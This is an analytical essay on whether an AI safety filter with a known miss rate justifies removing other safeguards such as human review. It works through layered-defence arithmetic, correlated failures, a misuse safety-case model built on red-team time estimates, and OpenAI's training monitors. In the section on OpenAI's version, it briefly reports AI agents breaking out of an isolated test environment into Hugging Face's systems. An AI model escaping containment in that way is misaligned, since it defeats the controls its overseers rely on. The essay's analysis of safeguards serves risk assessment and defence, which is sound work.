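# Whether a partial AI safety filter with a known failure rate justifies relaxing other safeguards

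## What is being decided, and the arithmetic behind it

Companies that run AI systems use automated filters to stop harmful requests, but these filters miss some of them. A firm that adds a filter has to decide what to do with its existing controls. For example, a firm might pay people to read the requests users send to its AI assistant and block the dangerous ones. These reviewers miss 50% of the harmful requests. The firm then builds a filter that misses only 10% in testing, and has to decide whether this justifies stopping the human review.

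The 10% and 50% figures support a decent argument for keeping the reviewers, even though 10% is so much smaller than 50% that dropping them may seem an easy choice.

Meta is making a choice of this kind. In March, it announced that over the next few years it would give more of its content enforcement to AI systems and rely less on outside vendors (Meta, 2026). These vendors include Accenture, whose moderators review posts by hand, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

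### The terms

A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or the size of a harm. Examples include filters, human review, limits on who may use a system, and isolating the system from the outside world. In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, uses the word more narrowly, for technical measures that developers take against misuse. That still covers safety training, real-time monitors, access rules for vetted users, and quick repair of weaknesses.

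A partial filter is an automated check that stops some harmful inputs, outputs or actions and misses others. A monitor is an automated check that watches what a system does and raises an alarm or blocks an action. Each has two error rates. The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that get through (false negatives), and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the check blocks (false positives).

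An operator can usually lower a filter's miss rate by accepting a higher false-alarm rate. A typical filter scores each request by how dangerous it looks and blocks those that score above a threshold the operator sets. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. A 10% miss rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate, since a filter could reach a miss rate of zero by blocking every request.

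Suppose the firm receives 10,000 harmful requests and a million harmless ones a year, and that at the chosen threshold the filter blocks 1% of the harmless ones. It then blocks 9,000 of the harmful requests and 10,000 harmless ones, so more than half of the requests it blocks are harmless. Someone has to deal with those 10,000 cases, and it is unclear who would do so if the firm no longer has reviewers.

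Exposure is the number of potentially harmful cases that reach the safeguards in a given period, here 10,000 a year. A firm's decisions about how to release a model can change exposure substantially, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science on risks from general-purpose AI. Remaining risk, which regulators tend to call residual risk, is the expected harm left after all the safeguards have acted.

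### One filter, two baselines

If the safeguards fail independently of each other, the remaining risk is a simple product:

expected harm = exposure × severity × m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

Severity is the average harm one case does if it gets through, and each m is the miss rate of one safeguard. The miss rates multiply because a harmful request does damage only if every safeguard misses it.

Safety engineers do the same multiplication in layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a method for judging whether an industrial process has enough protective devices. Himakuntala's *Creating a LOPA Project Report* describes the inputs as the frequency of the initiating event and the probability that each independent layer fails. Slides from Purdue University give the same justification as above, that an accident requires all the layers to fail.

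The word "independent" matters a great deal, since, as Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, safeguards that all fail in the same circumstances protect no better than one. For now, assume independence and count every harmful request as equally bad. The firm's options look like this:

| Safeguards in place | Combined miss rate | Harmful requests that get through, per year |
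|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10,000 |
| Human review alone | 50% | 5,000 |
| Filter alone | 10% | 1,000 |
| Filter and review | 5% | 500 |

Replacing human review with the filter would cut the number of harmful cases that get through from 5,000 to 1,000, a fall of 80%. But if the firm were already using both, only 500 cases would get through, and removing the reviewers would double that to 1,000. The firm ends up with the same filter and the same 1,000 cases either way, so the two comparisons differ only in their starting point.

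It helps to do this in general. Let H be the harm with neither safeguard, a the miss rate of the filter and b the miss rate of review. The filter alone leaves aH. The two together leave abH. So the value of keeping review, once the filter is running, is

aH − abH = a(1 − b)H

which here is 0.1 × 0.5 × 10,000, or 500 cases a year. Before the filter arrived, review was worth (1 − b)H, or 5,000 cases a year. The reviewers have not got any worse. They still catch half of what reaches them, but the filter has removed nine tenths of the harmful requests before they start. A defender of the reviewers can truthfully say that they halve the harm, and a critic can just as truthfully say that they now prevent a tenth of what they used to.

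The swap also gives the firm some room for growth. Say that exposure rises by a factor k after the firm replaces review with the filter. The gain is gone when

kaH = bH, that is, when k = b/a

With these miss rates k is 5, so the firm is back at 5,000 harmful cases once attempts reach 50,000 a year. If it keeps both safeguards, attempts can reach twice that number before harm returns to the same level, because the break-even factor is 1/a, or 10. If a firm starts with both and drops review, attempts would have to fall by half to keep harm where it was.

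The gain from the swap also disappears if the filter's miss rate rises from 10% to 50%, even with no growth in exposure. A smaller rise has the same effect when combined with more attempts. If attempts double and the miss rate reaches 25%, the firm is back to 5,000.

The fivefold margin comes from an example with a very good filter and rather poor reviewers, and Meta's figures suggest a much thinner one. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* relayed a Financial Times report in which Meta claimed that its language models catch 10% more violations than human reviewers and make 13% fewer errors. Working out the models' miss rate from the first figure requires knowing how much the reviewers miss. If they miss half, as in the example, the models catch 55% and miss 45%. Replacing the reviewers with the models then cuts harm by a tenth, and growth in exposure of about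 11% cancels that gain. Keeping both would let only 22.5% of violations through, provided that their failures were independent.

Meta has reported larger gains in some areas. In early tests, its AI systems found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught before, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Rely More Heavily On AI For Content Moderation*. That is a good reason to add the AI, but it doesn't show whether the reviewers can be removed, which depends on what they catch that the AI misses. Meta plans to keep human experts for its most serious decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police, so its choice is less stark than the firm's.

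Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, use a more refined version of the formula. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use.) They write the yearly risk as

R = N × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where N is the expected number of attempts, D is the expected damage of a successful one, f(t) describes how much time would-be attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success for somebody who spends time t. The integral is just the average chance of success. Safeguards in this model do not block a fixed share of attempts. They cost the attacker extra time, so that the same chance of success comes later and some attackers give up before they reach it. What the simpler formula treats as a fixed miss rate is here a result of how patient the attackers are.

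They also use a different baseline, which is the risk in a world where the developer never released the assistant. They subtract this to find how much risk the safeguarded assistant adds. A firm whose filter easily passes a comparison with its old reviewers could still do badly on this one.

### Three meanings of "justified"

Even with an agreed baseline, the firm needs to know what result would be good enough. In *Different Types of Risk Analysis*, a blog post on safety-critical systems, Koopman (2018) lists five established ways to decide this and suggests that engineers try them before inventing their own. These five methods reduce to three tests.

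Under the mildest test, the new arrangement must be no worse than the old one. Koopman gives the French version, *globalement au moins aussi bon*, which requires a level of risk at least as good as that of an equivalent existing system. EU railway companies may use comparison with similar systems as one of their grounds for accepting a risk, as van Veen (2014) explains in *Is it safe enough?*. Meta states a similar policy in *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, promising to deploy an AI system only after seeing it "consistently perform better than our current methods of content enforcement".

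The test assumes that the existing level of risk was acceptable, and van Veen makes the same point about the railway rules. The result also depends on which date is used as the baseline. A firm that replaces review with the filter on a single day passes, but one that adds the filter in January and drops review in June fails unless it may use December as its baseline. This is odd because the second firm had the better safety record in between. Anyone who applies this test should fix the comparison date before the filter goes live.

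A fixed limit avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on what came before. The EU rule that van Veen cites requires no further reduction for a technical failure on the railway that could lead directly to catastrophe once the failure rate is at or below 10⁻⁹ per operating hour. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives limits for one person's yearly risk of death: 1 in 1,000 for workers, and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who bear a risk in the wider interest of society. The HSE treats these as guidelines, but it normally rules out a risk in the unacceptable region whatever the benefits. Clymer and colleagues also use a limit, a threshold of expected harm above which the developer does not deploy.

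If the limit is 1,200 harmful cases a year, the firm may run the filter alone. If the limit is 800, it also needs the reviewers, and if the limit is 400, even both together are not enough.

Choosing the limit is the hard part. Article 9 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires that a high-risk system's residual risk "is judged to be acceptable". It calls for testing against probabilistic thresholds defined in advance, but does not specify the figures. There is also no established way to check a developer's decision to accept a risk before release, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Van Veen noticed the same weakness in the risk tables that railway companies draw up for themselves, where one organisation can mark a risk as unacceptable and another can mark the identical risk as merely worth reducing.

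The last test is whether a safeguard prevents enough harm to justify its cost, and whether the same money could do more elsewhere. Suppose that review costs the firm $2 million a year, with or without the filter. Without the filter, review stopped 5,000 harmful requests at $400 each. Behind the filter, it stops 500 at $4,000 each. That may still be worth paying if one in a thousand of those requests would have led to a death, since the firm would be paying $4 million per death prevented. It is a waste if the typical request would have produced something as minor as a rude poem. The firm might also do better to spend the $2 million on a stronger filter. Even without reviewers, a filter with a 5% miss rate would let through 500 harmful requests, the same number as the current filter and reviewers together, although it might block many more harmless ones.

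HSE allows regulators to deliberately weight this test in favor of safety, so that a safety measure stays unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. HSE also combines the tests by ruling out risks above the limit, weighing costs and benefits below it, and asking that any new option maintain or improve existing standards. A firm that already ran both safeguards and followed the whole scheme would find it hard to justify dropping review on cost alone.

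### Where the positions part

People answer the firm's question in broadly three ways. Some would trade safeguards against each other, and let the firm drop review whenever the remaining risk without it is low enough. Others would keep review however good the filter is, because each layer protects against mistakes about the rest. A third group expects the firm or its users to respond to the new protection by taking more risks, so that the filter prevents less harm than the formula predicts.

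All of them can accept the multiplication, but they disagree about its inputs. The calculation depends on three assumptions. The first is that the filter's miss rate is stable, so 10% in testing stays 10% in use, even against people who can simply try again. The second is that failures are independent, so reviewers catch half of what the filter misses, just as they catch half of everything else. The third is that behaviour stays the same, so there are 10,000 attempts both before and after the change. Clymer and colleagues make a similar assumption, that the number of attempts per year is fixed. They admit that some of their model's assumptions are false, but they think a developer can make all of them conservative.

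How wrong an assumption can be before the decision changes depends on the test the firm must meet. A firm that only has to do better than its old reviewers would still pass if attempts rose to 50,000 a year. Under a limit of 1,200 harmful cases, the same firm with the same filter would fail at anything over 12,000 attempts.

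## The case for dropping a safeguard when the remaining risk is low enough

People who would let the firm drop review point to its cost. If the $2 million a year spent on review could pay for something that stops 2,000 harmful requests instead of 500, keeping the reviewers lets through 1,500 more than necessary. On this view, a firm that never drops a safeguard is accepting extra harm, which is easy to overlook because nobody sees the measure it didn't buy.

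Besides requiring wages, review slows down honest users, shows their messages to strangers, and takes up the time of people who work on safety. Managers will tolerate only so much of this, so a safeguard that does little can displace one that would do more.

### The cost-benefit rule

Recall that review behind the filter prevents a(1 − b)H harmful cases a year. Let D be the average harm of one case in dollars, and C everything that review costs in a year. The firm should drop review when

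C > a(1 − b)HD

If the average case does $1,000 of harm, review prevents $500,000 of harm for $2 million, so it should go. Solving for a shows how bad the filter would have to be before review paid for itself:

a = C / ((1 − b)HD) = 2,000,000 / (0.5 × 10,000 × 1,000) = 0.4

At $1,000 a case, then, the reviewers are worth their cost only behind a filter that misses more than 40%.

The same reasoning applies to the filter. On its own it prevents 9,000 cases a year, but it prevents only 4,500 more if reviewers are already in place. A firm with cheap reviewers and a very expensive filter might do better to drop the filter.

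A firm should apply the rule to one safeguard at a time and redo the calculation after each removal. Suppose it has two filters that each miss 10% of harmful requests, independently of each other. Of 10,000 harmful requests, 100 get past both. Removing either filter lets 1,000 through, which is 900 more. Removing both lets all 10,000 through, which is 9,900 more, rather than the 1,800 you would get by adding the two separate increases. Two managers could therefore each show, correctly, that the other's filter isn't worth keeping, and if the firm acted on both findings it would have no protection.

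### Protection layers in chemical plants

Engineers developed layer of protection analysis (LOPA) partly to resist safeguards that their plants didn't need. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, recall that some early standards of the mid-1990s would have required automatic shutdown systems of a set reliability, with little regard for the protection a plant already had. Bridges and Dowell, who helped invent LOPA, say that some of its originators needed it to defend plants that were already adequately protected. They still see a tendency in the industry to overestimate risk and buy unnecessary safety systems. Too many automatic shutdown systems can even cause harm, because they stop plants unnecessarily and accidents are more likely when a plant restarts.

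The method gives credit only to layers that meet four conditions, which Purdue University's training slides set out. A layer must be designed to prevent the specific hazard, be independent of the other layers and of whatever starts the accident, cut the risk at least tenfold, and be auditable. Training and preventive maintenance get no credit. An operator's response to an alarm can be credited once, as a tenfold reduction, if the plant always has someone at the alarm, trains them to respond, and leaves them about 20 minutes to act. HSE gives the same figure, a 10% chance that the operator fails to act correctly, as the typical assumption for a well designed system.

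Here is one of Purdue's calculations. A control system fails once in ten years, the operator misses the problem one time in ten, and a pair of check valves fails one time in ten:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 accidents per year

If the accident could cause a severe injury, the target in the slides is 0.0001, so the plant needs another tenfold reduction. Adding a relief valve, which fails one time in a hundred according to the slides, would lower the frequency to 0.00001, a tenth of the target. The plant could then stop relying on the check valves and still meet the target exactly. If the accident could kill someone, however, the target would be 0.00001 and the plant would need every layer.

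By these standards, the AI firm's filter only just qualifies for credit, because it misses 10% of harmful requests. The firm's human reviewers miss half, so they don't qualify, and a LOPA analyst would calculate the same remaining risk with or without them. A rule meant to stop plants from overstating their protection therefore makes a weak safeguard easier to drop.

But the rules can also reduce the credit given to the strong safeguard. Workers often have to close a second valve next to a relief valve for maintenance, and they sometimes forget to reopen it. Bridges and colleagues report that several companies found relief valves failing 0.1% to 2% of the time, while workers had left the neighbouring valve closed about 1% to 4% of the time, even when it was tagged to stay open. The industry's guidelines committee therefore credited such a relief valve with only a tenfold reduction in risk,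 unless an independent audit shows that the plant's error rate is below 0.5% or the plant installs something more reliable. With that lower credit, the plant in the example can't give up its check valves. An AI firm should likewise count the hours when an engineer has switched the filter off for a repair and forgotten to turn it back on.

### The nuclear regulator's limits

American nuclear regulators allow such trades too, but on tighter terms. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides whether a reactor's operator may change the design or procedures on which its licence rests. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, gives five principles for these changes:

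1. The change meets current regulations, unless the operator is asking for an exemption.
2. It is consistent with layered defence.
3. It keeps sufficient safety margins.
4. Any increase in risk is small and in keeping with the NRC's safety goals.
5. The operator monitors the effects afterwards.

An operator therefore has to show more than a low calculated risk. To judge that risk, the NRC looks mainly at core-damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that severely damage a reactor's core.

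| Increase in core-damage frequency, per reactor per year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Less than 10⁻⁶ | Considers it, usually without needing the plant's total |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Considers it only if the plant's total is reasonably shown to be below 10⁻⁴ |
| More than 10⁻⁵ | Does not normally consider it |

Suppose a plant has a total of 5 × 10⁻⁵, or one core-damage accident in 20,000 years of operation, and wants to drop a test, which would add 4 × 10⁻⁶. The NRC would consider the request, but not if the plant's total were 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. A second set of limits, ten times stricter, applies to accidents that release a lot of radioactive material before people nearby can take shelter or leave. The NRC treats all these limits as approximate and reviews a request more closely the nearer it comes to a limit.

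The NRC also expects operators to track the cumulative effect of their changes, which addresses the problem of the two managers. An operator that bundles several changes must not make a common type of accident more likely in exchange for making a rare one less likely.

This is stricter than the cost-benefit rule. The NRC considered letting operators drop any measure beyond what adequate protection requires if its benefits didn't justify its cost, but decided against it because the estimates were uncertain and new safety issues kept emerging even in a mature industry. So the nuclear example supports trading safeguards against each other, but only within a small allowance for added risk.

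The NRC leaves plants a fair amount of freedom within that allowance, saying that it does not mean to prevent changes in how they achieve layered defence. It also prefers engineered systems to procedures that people must carry out, whereas in the firm's case defenders of layered defence want to keep the people. In June, the NRC (2026) gave risk estimates a further role by endorsing a risk-informed method as an alternative to the existing criteria for evaluating changes to a facility.

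### Blood donation

Blood services have relaxed a safeguard while relying on a test whose limitation is well understood. Nucleic acid testing looks for HIV's genetic material in donated blood, but it can miss an infection only a few days old, when there is too little virus to find. America's Blood Centers (2023) puts this window at ten days or less.

American blood services backed up the test by turning away men who had recently had sex with a man. The waiting period was once twelve months, and later three. Even three months is about nine times as long as the window, and America's Blood Centers called it "highly conservative".

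On 11 May 2023, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended replacing this rule with questions about individual behaviour that are the same for every donor, regardless of sex. According to AABB (2023), an association for blood and transfusion medicine, the FDA drew on British and Canadian data, surveillance of American donors and data on the test's performance. Donors must wait if, in the past three months, they have had anal sex and either a new partner or more than one partner. This is because they are more likely to have an infection too recent for the test to find, according to *FDA Finalizes Move to Recommend Individual Risk Assessment* on the US government's HIV website.

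The FDA also recommends turning away people who take medicines to treat or prevent HIV, because these medicines can reduce the virus to a level the test cannot detect even though it is still in the body.

The FDA kept a second safeguard but focused it on the infections that the test is likely to miss. The old rule turned away men in long monogamous relationships, for whom a three-month wait added very little protection beyond the test. An AI firm could similarly have its reviewers read only the kinds of request that the filter handles badly. This might preserve most of the benefit of review at a fraction of the cost. But the firm would first have to identify those kinds of request, and it has no equivalent of the biology that blood services use to work out which infections a test is likely to miss.

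*Effect of donor exclusion criteria on blood safety and volume of donations*, a systematic review of modelling studies, estimates the risk from relaxing such rules in several ways, including replacing a permanent ban with a five-year wait. Every plausible scenario increased the risk of HIV, by between 0.001 and 0.120 infected units per million donations. The total remaining risk was between 0.05 and 1.10 per million. For the 17 million donations made each year in the World Health Organization's European Region, that means at most two extra infected units. All these changes would break a rule against any increase in risk, but the risk could easily fall within a fixed limit or be outweighed by the value of having more donors.

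*Current advances in 2025*, a review by an AABB committee, reports that the remaining risk from window-period HIV infections fell from 0.45 per million donations under the twelve-month wait to 0.23 under the three-month wait. New HIV infections among donors also fell by about half, so any increase due to the shorter wait was probably too small to notice against the general decline. This is decent evidence that shortening the wait did no serious damage. It provides little evidence about the individual questions, because the FDA introduced them in 2023, the last year covered by the surveillance data.

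### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

Clymer and colleagues propose a way to make this kind of estimate for an AI assistant that could help someone cause large-scale harm. They focus on novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The developer has to find out how much of a novice's time the safeguards take up.

The developer first has experts write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team, people paid to break the developer's safeguards, then tries to get the assistant to answer them. The developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant would be without safeguards) and records how long each red team member took.

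The developer tests account bans separately. Nobody loses an account in the main test, but the developer adds time to a person's score whenever they would have been banned. It works out how much time to add by having another team try to get around the identity checks on new accounts. The combined results give E(r), the time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards.

The next step converts this into a chance of success:

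p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Q is the number of requests a novice makes per day. p_pre gives the novice's chance of success after a given number of days with an unsafeguarded assistant, and p_post gives it with safeguards. The equation means that with safeguards, the novice reaches the same chance of success E(r) days later.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack requires 60 answers from an AI assistant, and that someone who has them all has a one in ten chance of succeeding. At two requests a day, a novice needs 30 days with an assistant without safeguards. If getting the requests past safeguards takes another 45 days, the novice needs 75. Suppose also that 100 people try each year, and that 40 would keep going for 30 days but only 10 for 75. The expected number of successful attacks is then 4 a year without safeguards and 1 with them.

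Some attacks would happen even without the assistant. Suppose a novice working without it would need 120 days, and 5 people a year would keep trying that long, each with the same one in ten chance of success. That gives 0.5 attacks a year, so releasing the assistant with its safeguards adds another 0.5. The developer multiplies this increase by the damage an attack would cause, and compares the resulting added risk with its limit.

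A developer can use the same model to decide whether to drop a safeguard. If 25 of the 45 days come from account bans, a novice needs only 50 days without them. If 20 people would keep trying that long, there would be 2 successful attacks a year, and the assistant would add 1.5 attacks a year instead of 0.5. The developer may then drop the bans if its limit is 2, but not if its limit is 1.

Most of the inputs, however, come from expert judgement:

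| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Time needed to get past the safeguards | Red-team tests, extrapolated |
| Time lost to account bans | A separate red team, with expert judgement about illegal methods |
| Chance of success with an unsafeguarded assistant, and the rate of requests | Expert estimates based on tests of what the AI can do |
| Chance of success without the assistant | Expert estimate |
| Number of attempts a year | Expert estimate |
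| How long people keep trying | Expert estimate |
| Damage from a successful attack | Expert estimate |

The red team can measure how long it takes to reach 60 answers, but not how many would-be attackers have the patience to spend 75 days on it, and the result in the example depends entirely on that number. Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", although they think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none.

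The developer also keeps testing after release instead of relying on a single estimate. If it expects the risk to exceed the limit, it has one month to respond by repairing the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access. In a simulation with example parameters, a technique that defeated all the safeguards took three months to push the risk over the limit, so one month was soon enough. The paper acknowledges that the one-month deadline is arbitrary. The approach also depends on attacks taking a long time, so it would not work for a harm that someone could cause with a few requests in an afternoon.

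### What to do when the inputs are guesses

The main objection to this position is that AI developers don't have good enough numbers to use it. Blood services can check their estimates against millions of donations, and chemical plant operators can take out a valve and test it. Nobody has a comparable record of AI-assisted attacks. The errors also multiply. If the estimates of the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage could each be ten times too high or too low, the combined estimate would be off by a factor of 1,000 when all three are wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, but the corresponding range is still a factor of about 54 either way (10 to the power of √3). A developer whose estimate comes out at half its limit therefore couldn't be confident that the true risk is below the limit.

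Defenders of the position can reply that the firm must either keep the reviewers or drop them, and that either choice implies an estimate of harm. If the firm cares only about cost and harm, keeping them implies that the average case does at least $4,000 worth of harm, since that is what it costs to stop one, and dropping them implies that it does less. The firm makes this judgement even if it refuses to write down a number, but others then find it harder to check.

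I find this reply convincing as far as it goes.

Some decisions need fewer of the uncertain numbers. To find out whether the filter alone does better than review alone, the firm needs only their two miss rates, because the number of attempts and the damage per case are the same for both. The firm also needs the number of attempts and the damage per case when it compares the remaining risk with a fixed limit or with the cost of review.

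The numbers for valves are also less certain than the objection implies. LOPA estimates are meant to be accurate only to within a factor of ten or so. Bridges and colleagues complain that many plants take failure rates from a handbook without checking them against their own equipment. They think plants should report 20 to 100 near misses for every accident with losses, but estimate that they actually report about two. Engineers still use the method, with rules that limit how much credit a plant can claim.

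Uncertainty about the damage should often make a firm keep a safeguard, even under the cost-benefit rule. Suppose the firm is 99% sure that the average harmful request does $100 of damage, but thinks there is a 1% chance that the figure is $1 million. The expected damage per request is 0.99 × $100 + 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,099. At that figure, review prevents about $5 million of harm a year, well above its cost. A firm that used only the most likely figure, $100, would misapply the rule and drop review, because it would calculate that review prevents $50,000 of harm a year, less than its cost.

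The small chance of a much worse accident is easy to leave out of a risk analysis. Before the explosions at the Buncefield fuel depot in Britain, most analysts would have expected an overflowing petrol tank to cause a serious but contained fire, according to Bridges and colleagues. The explosions and fire engulfed 20 large storage tanks and cost about £1 billion. Safeguards that the industry now considers necessary would have looked excessive in an analysis done beforehand.

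People can also distort the numbers on purpose. Bridges and colleagues describe analysts who "cook" a calculated risk that is too high by adding favourable factors that may not apply, such as a low chance that anyone will be nearby. An AI developer that wants to save money on reviewers has the same temptation, and can do this more easily when most of its inputs are expert estimates.

Both industries deal with this by putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to rely on the number. The NRC requires an operator who requests a change to justify its methods and data. In LOPA, a plant that claims a lower failure rate than the published one must defend it statistically and in writing. How much evidence the AI firm would need depends on how close its decision is. At $1,000 of harm per case, dropping review would still be right even if the filter's true miss rate were almost four times the measured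 10%. At $3,500 per case, a true miss rate of 12% would make it a mistake.

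## The case for keeping every layer, and the problem of shared failures

Before switching on the filter, the firm knows that about 1,000 harmful requests a year will get through. People who want to keep every layer say those requests are the reason to have reviewers. They can agree that the filter is much better than the reviewers and still want another safeguard to catch what it misses.

Layered defence, which many engineers call defence in depth, means using several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. AI developers widely endorse it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, they typically use several complementary measures instead of relying on one. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists defence in depth among the company's core principles and describes it as stacking interventions "to create safety through redundancy".

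How much safety redundancy creates depends on how often the layers fail together.

### Swiss cheese and nuclear reactors

James Reason, a British psychologist who studied accidents, gave the best-known picture of layered defence when he compared safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. The holes in a slice are the conditions in which that safeguard fails, and, as Dung and Mai explain, an accident normally happens only when the holes in every slice line up. Reason added that the holes open, close and move. For example, a reviewer who is alert in the morning may miss things at the end of a long shift. He also warned about "latent conditions", such as understaffing or poor design, which can go unnoticed for years before they contribute to an accident. One such condition can weaken several safeguards at once.

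Nuclear engineers were using layered defence well before Reason drew his picture. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) takes its definition from the NRC, which calls for independent and redundant layers so that "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon". The NRC's examples include access controls, physical barriers and emergency response. These layers do different jobs. A containment building can't stop a reactor from overheating, but it can hold in radioactive material after the core has melted.

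The NRC's wording doesn't rule out ever removing a layer. A plant with four good layers could drop one without relying exclusively on any of the other three. The AI firm has only two layers, review and the filter, so if it dropped review it would rely on the filter alone.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies the Swiss cheese model to AI, arguing that current safeguards all have flaws but several together can protect much better than one. The 2025 edition, which Dung and Mai quote, concluded that no method available at the time could reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs.

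### OpenAI's version

OpenAI has turned layered defence into a set of rules for training. In July 2026, during a security test, AI agents running on its models broke out of an isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. (Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success.) Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and admits that developers will struggle to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

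OpenAI's guidelines describe three kinds of safeguard, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The first, alignment training, aims to make the model less likely to misbehave. Containment restricts what the model can reach if it misbehaves anyway. Monitoring looks for signs of trouble, and should have a low miss rate, alert a person on call and automatically pause a run before it does harm. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not how OpenAI or its customers use a finished model.

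These layers can be expensive. Monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The stricter security standards have also delayed research.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less sure how the model will behave, and more on alignment and controls on the wider system once people are using the model. This shift is closer to trading safeguards against each other than the phrase "keep every layer" suggests, although OpenAI says it checks at each stage whether the combined protection is sufficient.

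### Severe harm and an uncertain miss rate

Ee and colleagues find that industries with layered defence tend to have very damaging failures, complex technology, and risks that are hard to predict. The AI firm's case for keeping review is stronger if it shares these features.

Irreversible harm matters because it takes away the chance to correct a mistake. Suppose the firm drops review and finds out six months later that the filter misses far more than 10%. Hiring reviewers again would keep the damage modest if the extra requests produced spam, but it would come too late if one of them helped somebody kill people. Keeping review for another year costs $2 million, but it gives the firm a year of evidence about the filter while review is still in place as a backup.

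Doubt about the miss rate also makes review more valuable. Suppose the firm is 95% confident that the filter misses 10%, but thinks there is a 5% chance it will fail completely, perhaps because attackers find and share a way around it.

| Harmful requests that get through, per year | Filter misses 10% | Filter misses everything | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,450 |
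| Filter and review | 500 | 5,000 | 725 |

Review is now expected to stop 725 harmful requests a year instead of 500, and more than a third of those 725 come from the unlikely case in which the filter breaks. If the limit is 1,200 harmful requests getting through a year, the filter alone meets it based on its test result but exceeds it once the firm accounts for its doubts about the filter. The filter and review together meet the limit in both cases.

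A supporter of the cost-benefit rule can accept all of this, because it only changes the rule's inputs. The calculation also assumes that whatever defeats the filter does not make the reviewers less effective.

### The arithmetic of failing together

In January 1961, an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. One of them began its detonation process. Ee and colleagues recount that this bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, the break-up of the aircraft made two more ineffective, and the fourth prevented a detonation.

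Ee and colleagues use the Goldsboro accident to warn against relying on one layer, or even a handful. The accident disabled three mechanisms, which also makes it a good example of shared failure, where safeguards miss the same case more often than chance would predict. If three mechanisms each fail 1% of the time, independently, all three fail together one time in a million.

For two safeguards with miss rates a and b, the chance that both miss a harmful case is

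P(both miss) = ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

The first term is the product from the simple formula, and the second corrects for shared failure. ρ is the correlation between the two safeguards' misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated, positive if the safeguards tend to miss the same cases, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. The formula is the definition of correlation, rearranged. The square root comes from the standard deviation of an event with probability a, which is √(a(1 − a)).

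Take two filters that each miss 10%. The product is 1%, and the square root is 0.09. If ρ is 0.5, the pair misses

0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055

or 5.5% of harmful cases, more than five times what the simple product predicts.

When two layers have different miss rates, the correlation between their misses can't reach 1. The firm's filter misses 10% of harmful requests and its reviewers miss 50%, so at most 10% can get past both. This happens when ρ is one third. At that point the reviewers catch nothing that the filter misses, even though they would still catch half of all harmful requests if they worked alone.

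### Cases that are hard for everyone

Safeguards can share failures even when none was copied from another. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed this in 1985 for software in which several separately written programs do the same job so that one can cover for another's mistakes. Some inputs are harder than others for any programmer to handle, so even programs written by people who never speak to each other will tend to fail on the same ones.

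Imagine that 90% of harmful requests are easy, and any decent filter misses 1% of them. The other 10% are hard, and any filter misses 91% of them. Each filter's overall miss rate is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.91 = 0.1

so it misses 10%, just as before. But two such filters both miss

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.91² = 0.083

or 8.3%. The second filter has barely helped. This happens even though, on any particular request, one filter's mistake tells you nothing about whether the other will make one. The correlation, which works out at 0.81, comes entirely from the mix of easy and hard requests.

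Adding more filters of the same kind lowers the miss rate slowly. Three together miss 7.5%, and ten miss 3.9%. By contrast, Dung and Mai calculate that ten safety techniques that each fail independently 10% of the time would all fail together once in 10 billion times.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives the probability that both safeguards miss a case as the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance between them, which measures how far the same cases are hard for both. The covariance can be negative, which makes a joint miss less likely than if the failures were independent. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed that this is possible in principle when developers deliberately use different methods.

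For example, suppose half of harmful requests are in rare languages and the other half are disguised in long conversations. One filter misses 19% of the rare-language requests and 1% of the long conversations, and the other has the reverse rates, so each misses 10% overall. If their misses are independent within each group, together they miss 0.19% of harmful requests, about a fifth of the 1% they would miss if their misses were independent overall.

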